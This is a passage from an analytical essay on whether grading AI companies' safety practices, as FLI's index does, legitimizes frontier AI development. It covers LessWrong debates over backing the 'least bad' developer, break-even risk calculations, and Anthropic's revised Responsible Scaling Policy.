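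The comparison should also include the benefits of the rules. Witt mentions the millions of prisoners of war who survived. A reviewer in The Forward compared humane war to slavery with fewer beatings, which nobody today would accept as a substitute for abolition. That is a good objection to offering reform in place of abolition, but it doesn't show that an enslaved person gained nothing from fewer beatings, or that it was wrong to call one owner crueller than another.

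Moyn's argument also applies more directly to safe practices than to scorecards. He argues that people tolerated wars more easily because the suffering became less visible, but a published F exposes a company's failings. A closer parallel would be a company whose testing prevents accidents that might have turned the public against it. Someone who took that parallel seriously would have to regret the testing itself, whether or not anyone graded it.

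### A monstrous system that passes its review

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire that makes a similar complaint about research on AI ethics. In it, an imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, grinds old people into food. An algorithm searches social-media and communications data for people with few social connections, a vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. The narrators review the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, principles that researchers commonly used to assess algorithms at the time.

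The engineers check whether the system is fair by comparing how often it selects people of each race and gender. At first it selects 44.6% of cisgender white men and far fewer people in most other groups. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all thirty groups are between 41% and 57%. The company achieved this by raising the other groups' rates while the rate for cisgender white men stayed the same. The average across the groups rises from 9% to about 50%, so if the groups are equally large, the fairer system kills more than five times as many people.

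The other improvements are similar. Each victim gets ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. If the relatives think the company chose wrongly, it will supply another elderly person at a discount. The drone lists the variables behind its decision, and members of the public can try the model on their own photographs. The narrators are satisfied, though they admit that a critic might object that "they're making people into sausage" and accuse the reviewers of legitimising the company's actions "with the stamp of scientific approval".

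The system passes because the review has no category for killing people. A reviewer could add one, as FLI's index does for the worst harm, but that is not enough if high grades in other categories can offset a failing one. Under FLI's averaging rule, Logan-Nolan could get an F for killing people and still earn a B+ overall if it got top marks in every other category. *A Mulching Proposal* is therefore a better objection to overall grades than to grading itself.

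The narrators also serve different people than FLI's reviewers do. The narrators improve the system on the company's behalf, and its executives welcome the free advertising from notices sent to people who narrowly escape selection. FLI publishes criticism that outsiders can use against the companies. Another difference is that readers of the satire know from the start that mulching is murder, and no fairness score could change their minds. People disagree about whether frontier development is wrong, so a respectable score could do more to legitimize an AI company's work than it could Logan-Nolan's.

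*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel, turns to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems follow human values. A language model now picks victims according to each community's values, and one satisfied resident says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." The model is certified as "aligned" if it passes a set of tests, one of which checks whether it cites the right section of the community's constitution while mulching. The narrators say their benchmark "does not measure moral correctness; however, it is widely used".

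That resident could choose between two kinds of mulching but could not refuse both. A ranking of AI companies can leave its readers in a similar position, because they can prefer one developer to another but the table has no option for "none of them". In a note outside the satire, Hong and colleagues write that they do not think all alignment practices are evil, but worry that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough when technology can still do harm. Graders could accept that criticism and keep grading, as long as they said openly what their criteria left out.

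### What remains for evidence

Step 2 fails as a claim about what graders mean, but an abolitionist can reword it as a claim about what readers infer. Many readers may conclude from the grades that frontier development is acceptable when companies do it well, even if the graders don't mean that. Readers could easily draw that conclusion, and if they do, the rest of the argument still has to be answered.

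What people infer from a ranking depends on what they already believe and on why they think it was published. A newspaper that ranked murderers by gentleness would not persuade its readers that murder was acceptable, because they already believe it is wrong. Many readers of an AI scorecard have no firm view of frontier development, and they may assume that the publisher wants them to favour the companies at the top. Deephouse and colleagues, drawing on work by Leigh Tost, suggest that people usually judge an organisation's legitimacy quickly, by accepting the cues around them, and think harder when someone contests it. If that is right, the letter grades and the order of the table may influence casual readers more than the written findings do. But this is a general theory about organisations, and it does not show how people read AI scorecards.

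Graders can try to prevent the inference by writing beside the table that no grade is permission to build, or even that every company listed should stop. Either statement is consistent with the grades, as the analysis of gentle murder shows, but readers may not notice the statement. A researcher could test its effect by showing one group the plain scorecard, a second group the scorecard with the statement, and a third group neither, then asking everyone whether they would support a halt. If the argument is right, support should be lowest in the group that saw the plain scorecard. If support is higher in that group, perhaps because the low grades alarmed people, abolitionists would have a reason to publish grades.

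Opinion is only part of step 4, since a halt also depends on what legislators and companies do. Even full agreement about the general effects of grading might not settle step 5, because the answer depends on how likely a halt is to begin with. Suppose a halt would certainly prevent a catastrophe, the risk without a halt is 20%, and grading improves practices enough to cut that risk to 18%. If grading also lowers the chance of a halt from 2% to 1%, the overall risk falls from 19.6% to about 17.8%, and an abolitionist should want the grades. If it lowers the chance of a halt from 40% to 30%, the overall risk rises from 12% to 12.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why abolitionists who think a halt is achievable have more reason to worry about scorecards than those who think it is very unlikely.

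## "Least bad" and "acceptable"

A least-bad judgement is the claim that one company is less harmful or dangerous than its rivals. It leaves open whether that company is acceptable, but people easily hear more in it than that. With A and B standing for two companies, there are four claims to keep apart:

1. A is better than B.
2. A is good.
3. A may do what it does.
4. We should support A.

Ranking a company as the least dangerous doesn't imply that it is safe, that it has a right to build frontier AI, or that others should help it. A man who drives home after three drinks is less dangerous than one who does it after eight, but he isn't a safe driver and has no right to be on the road. His friends shouldn't lend him their car either, since he could take a taxi.

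The comparison alone does not establish any of the stronger claims. A is good only if it meets a standard that both companies might fail. Whether its conduct is permissible depends on its alternatives, including stopping, and on whether some things are forbidden however badly one's rivals behave. Whether we should support A depends on what our support would cause. People can support A while denying that it is good, as voters do when they back a bad candidate to keep out a worse one.

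Many people who follow the AI companies closely consider one company the least bad without considering it acceptable. On LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI argue, one commenter called Anthropic's work "the least horrible version of the worst idea in human history". The commenter thought nobody should build a superhuman intelligence they did not understand, but still rated Anthropic "above replacement level", a sports term for better than whoever would otherwise have the job.

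### Why the zero point matters more than the order

Another LessWrong commenter asked people to score AI companies by their effect on the future per dollar they spend. A company would get −100 if it were the worst, −50 if it were half as bad, and +50 if it did half as much good as the worst did harm. Ben Pace, a forum administrator, answered that his uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude but that the numbers were all negative. A second person put the average company at −100 and Anthropic at −75.

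Under that second answer, the average company scores −100 and Anthropic scores −75, so moving a dollar from the average company to Anthropic improves the future by 25, but spending a new dollar on Anthropic makes it worse by 75. If both scores were 90 points higher, the average company would be at −10 and Anthropic at +15. The ranking would be the same and moving a dollar would still gain 25, but a new dollar spent on Anthropic would now do good. The gap between the scores is therefore enough to decide whether to switch companies, but a customer deciding whether to spend new money needs to know whether the company's score is above zero.

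Real decisions can be of either kind. Someone who cancels ChatGPT as part of the QuitGPT boycott and pays Anthropic the same amount is switching. An engineer who joins Anthropic instead of OpenAI is also switching. But an engineer who would otherwise have worked outside AI is adding to the industry, and so is an investor who moves money into it from elsewhere. A ranking doesn't help the last two people, because it would look the same if every company on it were harmful.

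The published scorecards have no zero of this kind. FLI's lowest grade is an F, and the lowest possible total on AI Lab Watch was 0%. Both mean that a company has few or no good practices, which is different from doing no harm. A company that scores 27% appears to be about a quarter of the way to being good, but its effect on the future could still be −75.

Scores per dollar also leave out a company's size. If Anthropic is at −75 and spends twice as much as a rival at −100, Anthropic does 150 units of damage and the rival does 100. The least bad company can therefore do the most harm because it has been the most successful. The commenter who proposed the scale asked people to imagine companies of equal size, out of concern that the scores would otherwise be unfair to small ones, whose mere existence adds a competitor to the race. Assuming equal size is sensible for comparing conduct, but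 investors and customers change how big the companies are.

The commenter who gave Anthropic −75 was unsure even of the companies' order. They saw a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that Anthropic would turn out to be the worst, because its partial attention to safety could create a false sense of security and block good regulation. In the same comment, they recommended SaferAI's ratings to the questioner, so someone can evidently think that every company does harm and still find a scorecard worth reading.

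### The case for backing the safer builder

The best argument for acting on a least-bad judgement assumes that someone will build the technology anyway. If so, shunning every builder prevents nothing, while moving money, staff and customers to the most careful one lowers the risk. Some people have already chosen their jobs this way. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on LessWrong, the campaigner Samin wrote in 2025 that dozens of people who would not have helped make OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's systems more capable were doing that work at Anthropic. They thought having Anthropic at the frontier was good for the world, but he told them it was not.

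One reply to Samin defended Anthropic by describing it as a middleman. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had never existed, investors would still fund AI research and researchers would still do it, but the money would pass through OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would lobby much harder against regulation. In the commenter's view, a company would lose its investors and customers if it stopped working on capabilities, so it could only decide how much of the money passed through it and what share of that went to safety.

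The commenter supported this with rough figures of $200 billion a year for capabilities and $0.1 billion for safety. If a careful company raised those totals to $210 billion and $1 billion, spending on capabilities would grow by 5% and spending on safety would become ten times as large. The commenter thought it would be odd if humanity could survive without the company's added spending but not with it.

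Another reader found nothing odd in it. This reader said that 22 years of research on how to keep advanced AI under control had not produced one result that the whole field recognised as a breakthrough, while capabilities researchers had produced one every few years. The reader argued that more money would not speed up safety research much, because each insight depends on earlier ones. The reader placed most hope in governments or some other coalition shutting AI research down before it was too late, in which case the extra 5% would use up time and the tenfold increase would help little. The two readers disagreed less about Anthropic than about whether safety research can succeed in time, which can't be settled by comparing companies.

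A safer developer might also influence norms and law. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said Anthropic might argue that a frontier company has more influence over regulation, can demonstrate safety practices that others then adopt, and can do research that requires the most advanced models. He did not claim that Anthropic had lived up to this, and he mentioned its initial opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

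Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. After New York's legislature passed the RAISE bill in 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark objected that it could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations and that 72 hours was too little time to report incidents. The bill's author called parts of this misleading. The bill covered only companies that spent over $100 million on computing for a final training run, courts typically kept maximum fines for severe violations, and financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents. But when Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, later ran for Congress, a political committee that Samin linked to Anthropic spent $0.5 million supporting him, while one that Samin linked to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $2 million opposing him. This is some evidence that the companies differ politically,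 even though Anthropic, the more careful one, had fought details of the bill.

Someone can support the safer AI developer without approving of AI development. In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, Westover advised people who work on AI capabilities, and who can't be persuaded to do anything else, to do it at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as second choice. Westover would rather they left capabilities work. The advice is consistent with that preference, just as telling Smith to murder gently is consistent with wanting him not to murder at all.

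### Whether someone will build it anyway

Companies at the frontier rely heavily on the premise. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society for the company, warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". A critic on LessWrong asked which less cautious actors Anthropic meant. The warning is reasonable about a slowdown that only some companies join, but it isn't a reason to oppose a halt that binds them all, since nobody could then catch up.

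David Krueger, one of FLI's reviewers, has argued that such a halt is possible. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, he said the companies' reasons for continuing included money, some people's wish to see AI replace humanity, and the belief that "If we don't do it, somebody else will". Krueger thought they were wrong to think nobody could stop the race. Frontier development needs enormous numbers of specialised chips and the energy to run them, and no company could keep up anything like the current pace without them.

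The premise that someone will build it is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company is the "somebody else" that its rivals point to. If each compares the danger it adds with the danger the others already pose, its own contribution always looks small, and the total keeps rising. A participant in the discussion under Samin's posts guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone stopped, advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later. The participant's example was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering. Many researchers had considered the technique, but they poured resources into it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. The estimate is a guess from 2025, and it describes a delay rather than a halt, but it still means that the leading companies can change how likely it is that someone builds advanced AI, and when.

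### Whether a company may race because others would do worse

The fullest argument about the third claim, that what a company does is acceptable, took place under one of Samin's posts in 2025. He wrote that nobody at Anthropic had a credible plan for controlling a system much smarter than people. He thought that, by the ordinary ethics of any safety-critical profession, a company should stop releasing state-of-the-art systems if its own staff and chief executive put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Nanda and Pace then argued at length over whether such a company could ever be justified in racing.

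Nanda judged actions by their consequences, especially when the stakes were this high, and he strongly favoured any action that made extinction less likely. He stressed that he was defending only the possibility that a plan roughly like Anthropic's could be right, not what Anthropic had actually done. He thought the company had sped up development and intensified commercial pressure, which was bad, and that one had to weigh this against its safety research and its part in establishing safety frameworks.

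Pace did not deny that racing might seem to have better consequences. He argued that people are bad at working out consequences and get better results by keeping to certain rules, even when breaking one looks worthwhile. For example, if an assassin is about to kill two people and promises to spare one if you kill the other, a court should still convict you of murder if you do it. He thought a rule of that kind should obviously apply to competing to be the first to build an "extinction machine".

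Nanda replied that the ban on murder works because almost everyone accepts it, so each violation damages something everyone relies on. No such agreement exists about AI, and the other companies would keep developing it if Anthropic stopped. Ordinary morality also allows exceptions when others have already broken the rules. He thought Allied soldiers were justified in killing Nazi soldiers, and he didn't want countries to give up their nuclear weapons while hostile countries kept theirs.

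Pace thought it would matter a great deal if Anthropic stopped. He asked when anyone had last shut down a multi-billion-dollar business for ethical reasons, let alone over the threat of extinction, and expected the shock to frighten the public and the staff of the other companies. He also argued that a rule can apply before there is general agreement on it. If chatbots encouraged thousands of people to kill themselves, he reasoned, the companies would have done wrong even if no government had yet prohibited it.

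Nanda then said the crucial difference was that a person you decide not to murder lives, whereas if you decide not to race, another company may build the system and everyone may die anyway. Pace answered that if you discover several people are each planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself merely because they would otherwise do it, even if your method is slightly less likely to succeed.

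Nanda thought the word "murder" obscured the issue, since nobody at Anthropic intends to kill anyone. He preferred the analogy of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The operation might kill the patient, but it lowers the overall chance of death. Pace pointed out that surgeons need consent. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be doing wrong, and liable if the patient died, however good the odds were.

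They tried other comparisons without agreeing. Pace compared the companies to political parties whose supporters want to commit genocide, and denied that the existence of such parties would justify founding a third with wiser leaders. Nanda was comfortable with founding it if it made genocide less likely. He also brought up the Covid pandemic, when governments used vaccines widely even though this might have helped resistant strains spread. Pace was unsure when asked about nuclear weapons. He said that if he believed nuclear war seriously threatened human survival, he might think it right for a country to disarm alone, and would think it should at the very least campaign openly for everyone to disarm.

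Eventually Pace described two kinds of company that he might find merely "morally murky". One would announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine, ask the public to shut down its whole industry, and lobby seriously for that. The other would never develop or release frontier capabilities, require its staff not to do so elsewhere, and use its work to make society more aware of the danger. He thought no existing company was close to either.

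Nanda took this to mean that they agreed in principle and were "just arguing over price". If a good enough reason could justify building, he argued, they had to examine the reasons. Someone else argued that a company's public plea to be shut down is less a good reason than a request for consent, since society then knows what the company is doing and can refuse. Nanda found that much more reasonable, though he doubted that governments' actions reflect what informed citizens want. Pace still thought Nanda had missed his main point, that people should distrust their own calculations exactly when those calculations favor crossing such a line.

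The example of Bob does show that "it will happen anyway" is not enough to make an act permissible. Otherwise, anyone who joined in a crime that others would have committed anyway would be innocent. But the example is weaker against a company that would lower the risk, because Bob's would-be killers all want him dead, while an AI company wants everyone to survive and thinks its involvement helps. The drunk driver is a closer comparison, because he also intends no harm and still shouldn't drive. If every other available driver were drunker and the passenger had to reach a hospital, many people would let him drive, but they would first want to know whether anyone had called an ambulance. An AI company in that position should likewise have to show that it had tried to get the whole industry stopped. In the thread, Samin similarly says that anyone who accepts a double-digit risk of extinction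 because rivals would be worse should ask governments to stop everyone, themselves included.

Consent is harder to handle, because billions of people bear the risk and nobody has asked them. One participant predicted that people who understood the danger would riot, and that hearing "our relative contribution to the omnicide was low" would not calm them. Another replied that the makers of nuclear weapons also put everyone's life at risk and met no worldwide riots. But public tolerance of a danger is poor evidence of consent, particularly when few people know how large the companies themselves believe it is.

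Both men could accept that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals. They disagreed about whether being better than one's rivals can excuse an act at all, so even a perfect safety ranking would not have changed either man's view on whether Anthropic may race.

### Elmore's case against sparing Anthropic

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks that least-bad judgements harm that cause in practice. In *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed"), she holds that it is evil for anyone to try to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus that it is safe and without the public's consent. She argues that Anthropic does the same harm as its rivals, and further harm by presenting itself as the good company.

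According to Elmore, a company with a reputation for conscience does further harm by protecting all the others, however reckless they are, and making it harder to pass laws that bind the industry. She says many people reason that "if the AI industry are not categorically bad, I can't oppose them". She adds that Anthropic gave idealistic young people permission to work on capabilities, and that its rivals have adopted its justifications for building AI.

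People sometimes reason like this, but the essay gives no evidence of how many do. People also often accept strict rules for industries that include some careful firms. The public still thinks kitchens need inspections, even though some food companies are careful, and legislators can point to a careful firm as proof that its competitors could meet a higher standard. More than 1,000 people signed the November 2026 statement against Anthropic's risk-taking, so its reputation doesn't fully protect even Anthropic. The recruitment argument is stronger, if Samin is right that dozens of people do this work at Anthropic who would not do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

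A ranking could strengthen such a shield, because first place in FLI's table is harder to dismiss than Anthropic's own advertising. But the same table gives Anthropic a D+ for existential safety, which could weaken the shield by contradicting any suggestion that superintelligence is safe in the company's hands.

Elmore also accuses Anthropic of using "selective counterfactuals" because it compares a world in which it builds frontier AI with one in which worse people do, and leaves out one in which it uses its money and influence to stop anyone building it. This is a good objection to any defence that considers only the first two options. Anthropic could answer that it has considered the third and thinks it unlikely to work. It should then give the public an estimate of the chances and explain what it has done to improve them.

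She claims that Anthropic takes public credit for lukewarm support of regulation while most of its private lobbying is the same as its competitors'. Outsiders cannot easily check private lobbying. The dispute over the RAISE bill partly supports her, but the spending on Bores is evidence that the companies do differ. She is right that Anthropic has weakened its voluntary commitments. She also claims that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long planned to win a cold war between the United States and China. The essay cites no documents for this, but her other arguments do not depend on it.

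Her second main argument is that attacking only xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is bad strategy. If campaigners succeeded, Anthropic would be "the last one standing", and their campaign would have won it the race. In her view, only a pause can bring down every company at once, so campaigners should oppose the attempt to build superintelligence rather than the misconduct of particular firms.

This argument works well against a campaign that moves business from one developer to another, because the industry stays the same size and its most respectable member grows. It works less well against a campaign that destroys companies. A movement strong enough to bring down Google DeepMind and OpenAI would probably have changed the law or public opinion in ways that also constrained Anthropic. A sole survivor would be easier to regulate than four competitors, and it could no longer use the other three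 as an excuse. Elmore could reply that it would also have the best staff, the most money and an enormous amount to gain, and that it could use foreign rivals as an excuse instead. How the last company would behave is uncertain, but campaigners who want no company to build frontier AI have good reason not to exempt one in advance.

Westover gives a reason for going easier on Anthropic. He had criticised the company for building superintelligence while its chief executive, as he remembered it, put the chance of near-extinction at around 25%, and he came to regret singling it out. He thinks it is best to hold true beliefs and act on them, second best to hold true beliefs and act inconsistently with them, and worst to hold false beliefs. People often pass through the second state on the way to the first, he argues, and if critics punish them there, they may resolve the inconsistency by deciding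 that AI isn't dangerous. An abolitionist can accept this argument and still condemn Anthropic for building superintelligence, while praising it for admitting the danger. But a critic who calls the frankest company the worst gives its competitors a reason to keep quiet about the danger.

Abolitionists rank companies too. Elmore calls Anthropic "if not the most evil AI company, the most insidious", and Pace thought it was doing more damage than OpenAI because it was so effective at drawing people who care about extinction into the industry. They judge companies by how much they help the race continue, whereas FLI's reviewers judge safety practices, so Anthropic could rank best with FLI and worst with abolitionists without contradiction.

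### A break-even calculation

Elmore's shield and the case for the safer builder are claims about two different probabilities. Supporting the safer company makes it more likely that this company will be the one to build, but may also make it more likely that anyone builds at all. An example shows how large the second effect has to be to cancel the first.

The numbers are illustrative. A participant in Samin's thread asked what an Anthropic employee should do who put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic built advanced AI and 30% if another company did. Call the companies A and B, and suppose that only one of them will be the builder. Without extra support, A's chance of being the builder is 50%, and support raises it to 70%. The chance that anyone builds starts at 70%. Then:

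total risk = chance that anyone builds × (A's chance of being the builder × 15% + B's chance × 30%)

| | No extra support for A | Support that leaves the chance of building unchanged | Support at the break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone builds | 70% | 70% | 80.8% |
| A's chance of being the builder | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Risk if someone builds | 22.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Total risk | 15.75% | 13.65% | 15.75% |

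If support for A has no effect on whether anyone builds, it cuts the total risk by about two percentage points. That benefit disappears if support raises the chance that anyone builds to 80.8% (15.75 ÷ 19.5). A shield that added five points to that chance would still leave the total risk lower than it would be without support, but one that added fifteen would leave it higher.

The effect of supporting A depends heavily on how likely it already is that anyone builds. If that chance is 90%, support for A lowers the risk even if it makes building certain, because 19.5% is less than 90% of 22.5%. People who think the technology is nearly inevitable are therefore right, given that belief, to ignore the shield. If the chance starts at 30%, the break-even point is 34.6%, so a shield that raises the chance by five points is enough to make support harmful. Much of the disagreement between Elmore and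 the defenders of Anthropic could come from different estimates of this starting chance.

The example also assumes that A is half as dangerous as B. If A's risk is 25% and B's is still 30%, the break-even point falls from 81% to about 73%, which leaves a margin of less than three points. FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade for existential safety, so their index doesn't support a gap as wide as 15% to 30%.

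The argument also assumes that only the first company builds. One objection in Samin's thread is that other companies will not give up just because Anthropic has finished. If both companies build and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or 40.5%, which is higher than if B had built alone. The participant who had suggested the figures replied that the first company need not keep a monopoly to do good, because it could influence how people first used the technology and what rules governments made. This influence might lower B's risk, but the argument would then depend on it as well as on careful engineering.

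Supporting A can lower the total risk from its starting point without being the best use of anyone's effort. At best it brings the total risk down to 13.65%. A campaign for a halt would do as well if it cut the chance that anyone builds from 70% to 60.7% and left A and B equally likely to be the builder. Campaigners who think they can cut that chance further should work for a halt, even if they agree that A is much safer than B. If Pace is right about Bob, this arithmetic bears only on whether other people should help A or work against it, not on whether A may build.

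A scorecard is a very weak form of support. If first place in a ranking raises A's chance of being the builder from 50% to 51%, the risk given that someone builds falls from 22.5% to 22.35%, and the break-even point is 70.5%. Such a ranking would do net harm if it made building even half a percentage point more likely, and net good if it made a halt more likely by any amount.

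## Rewarding improvement while the risk stays too high

The break-even calculation treats each company's risk as fixed, but graders hope to lower it. According to the "race to the top" theory, companies want to look responsible, so they will compete for better grades and become safer in the process. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes seven criteria for judging frameworks, gives the usual version of this theory. A company may improve its framework because it received a poor grade or wants to look "best in class". Both motives are stronger if the grades are public and the grading is seen as legitimate. FLI's index relies on the same mechanism.

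Anthropic also hoped for a race to the top when it published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a retrospective post, Anthropic (2026) counted this as a partial success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. So companies do seem to copy each other's safety practices, and they were doing so before FLI had graded any of them.

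Critics object that companies compete to outscore one another, which they can do without being safe. Anthropic ranked first in July 2026 with a score of 2.66, but any score above OpenAI's 2.28 would have put it there. A 4.0 would have demanded far more of the company for the same rank. A company will make an improvement for the sake of its grade only if the gain in reputation outweighs what it has to give up. Publishing a policy takes some staff time. Holding back a leading model until someone can show that it is safe could lose a company its customers and its lead, and a better grade is unlikely to make up for that. If this is right, grades should produce many easy improvements but few that hurt a company's business, least of all a halt to development.

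Narrowing the gap between companies still has some value. The nonprofit FAR.AI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker can try one company's model after another. The risk of misuse therefore depends heavily on the least protected model, so the public benefits when a careless company catches up, even if the leader doesn't improve. Catching up helps much less against loss of control, because one company with a powerful enough system could cause that catastrophe whatever its rivals did.

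A race to the top could in principle lead to a halt if the top grade required one, but a demanding top grade does not give companies a reason to reach it. The 2024 rubric allows for such a requirement. It does not define a credible framework by what companies currently do, and it suggests that the ideal one might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

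### Four editions of the index

Anthropic, the top-ranked company in July 2026, received these results in the four editions:

| Edition | Companies graded | Anthropic's overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | C |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ (2.64) |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ (2.67) |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ (2.66) |

Anthropic's grade rose after the first edition and has stayed level since. The best grade for existential safety has been a D or a D+ in every edition since 2025. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), FLI's announcement of the July 2025 edition, described "incremental progress" at some companies and dangerous gaps in controlling the systems they planned to build. That December, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) described a new report card that tech companies would not want to display.

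The latest grades do not suggest that companies are competing to be safer. Of the eight companies that FLI graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta improved, from a D to a D+. According to FLI's table, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept the same letter grade.

These comparisons are rough because FLI has changed the companies, the indicators and the reviewers. For the July 2026 edition, it added two indicators on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined the panel. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, so the company may have improved elsewhere but lost the gain on the new indicators. The recent changes in its score are also too small to mean much. Anthropic's score fell by 0.01 between the last two editions, but if just one of four reviewers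 raises a domain grade from B- to B, a company's overall score rises by 0.0125 (0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6).

Even perfectly comparable grades would be hard to interpret while AI systems keep getting more capable. FLI's 2026 report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. Suppose a company's precautions prevent 60% of the catastrophes its systems would otherwise cause. If its next systems are twice as dangerous, it has to prevent 80% to keep the risk the same, and 90% after another doubling.

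A steady grade therefore means a growing risk if the reviewers expect the same precautions every year. If they expect more precautions as systems become more dangerous, as they do under FLI's existential-safety standard, Anthropic's risk is roughly constant, but at a level the reviewers consider far too high.

### What improved, and why

Companies have made some of the improvements that graders ask for. Five of the nine companies answered FLI's voluntary survey in 2026. The survey exists only because of the index, so the index clearly caused that much disclosure. But its influence has limits. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition, and its overall grade dropped from a D to an F.

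Companies have also written better whistleblowing policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs, and Google DeepMind and Meta have shared some details. FLI's reviewers welcomed anonymous reporting channels and rules that cover violations of a company's safety framework. But even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company investigates reports and checks that the system works. The reviewers found that several companies' conduct did not match their policies. Meta, for example, was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

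Five of the nine graded companies now have a safety framework, and FLI's reviewers thought Meta's new one described the risks in more detail. Across the industry, the number of companies with frameworks has grown from four in the 2024 rubric to twelve in METR's August 2025 count.

It is harder to say how much of this the index caused. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, about half a year before the first edition, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. METR's twelve include Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic, none of which FLI grades. Four of the nine companies FLI does grade still have no framework. If grades were the main reason for publishing one, the companies with frameworks would probably be the ones FLI grades.

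New laws are another likely cause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. FLI notes that companies updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The index may still have affected what companies wrote or how soon they published it. A researcher could check for this effect by comparing how often companies adopted FLI's specific recommendations with how often they adopted similar measures that FLI had not mentioned.

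Most of these improvements are cheap for a company with billions of dollars, which fits the critics' prediction. They can still matter, since an engineer with an anonymous reporting channel might expose something serious. But a company can make all of them without delaying any models.

### Anthropic's new policy

A company gives up more to keep a commitment to pause. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training or delay releases whenever it lacked the safeguards its models required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy linked levels of capability to the measures needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic had to meet that standard whatever its competitors did.

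Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that obligation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. The total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

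The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help expert teams develop new biological or chemical weapons, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong case that its systems will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of its models, and to advise governments on detecting such threats. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

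An appendix sets out when it would still delay. Two of the commitments cover "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead**, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
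- **If every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safeguards**, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.

Under a third commitment, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. This puts a race to the top in writing, but it doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more.

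The appendix leaves out the case that worries people most. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build such a model, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards, so neither of its commitments to delay applies, even if the other rival is careful. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 still has an appendix on competitors.

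Anthropic gave further reasons in its February post. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its tests could no longer show that the biological risks were low, and could not show that they were high either, which made it difficult to convince anyone else. American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. The post cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

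The last argument counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor, because a weaker promise in plain language is better than a strong one that a company has made meaningless by quietly redefining its terms. Anthropic must also now publish regular reports on its systems' risks and admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must both approve the report. Outsiders will therefore know more about the danger than they did under the old policy, but Anthropic may still go ahead.

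However, a promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and competitors were always likely to make it hard. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some outsiders had understood the promise as protection against that pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

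### The other companies' retreats

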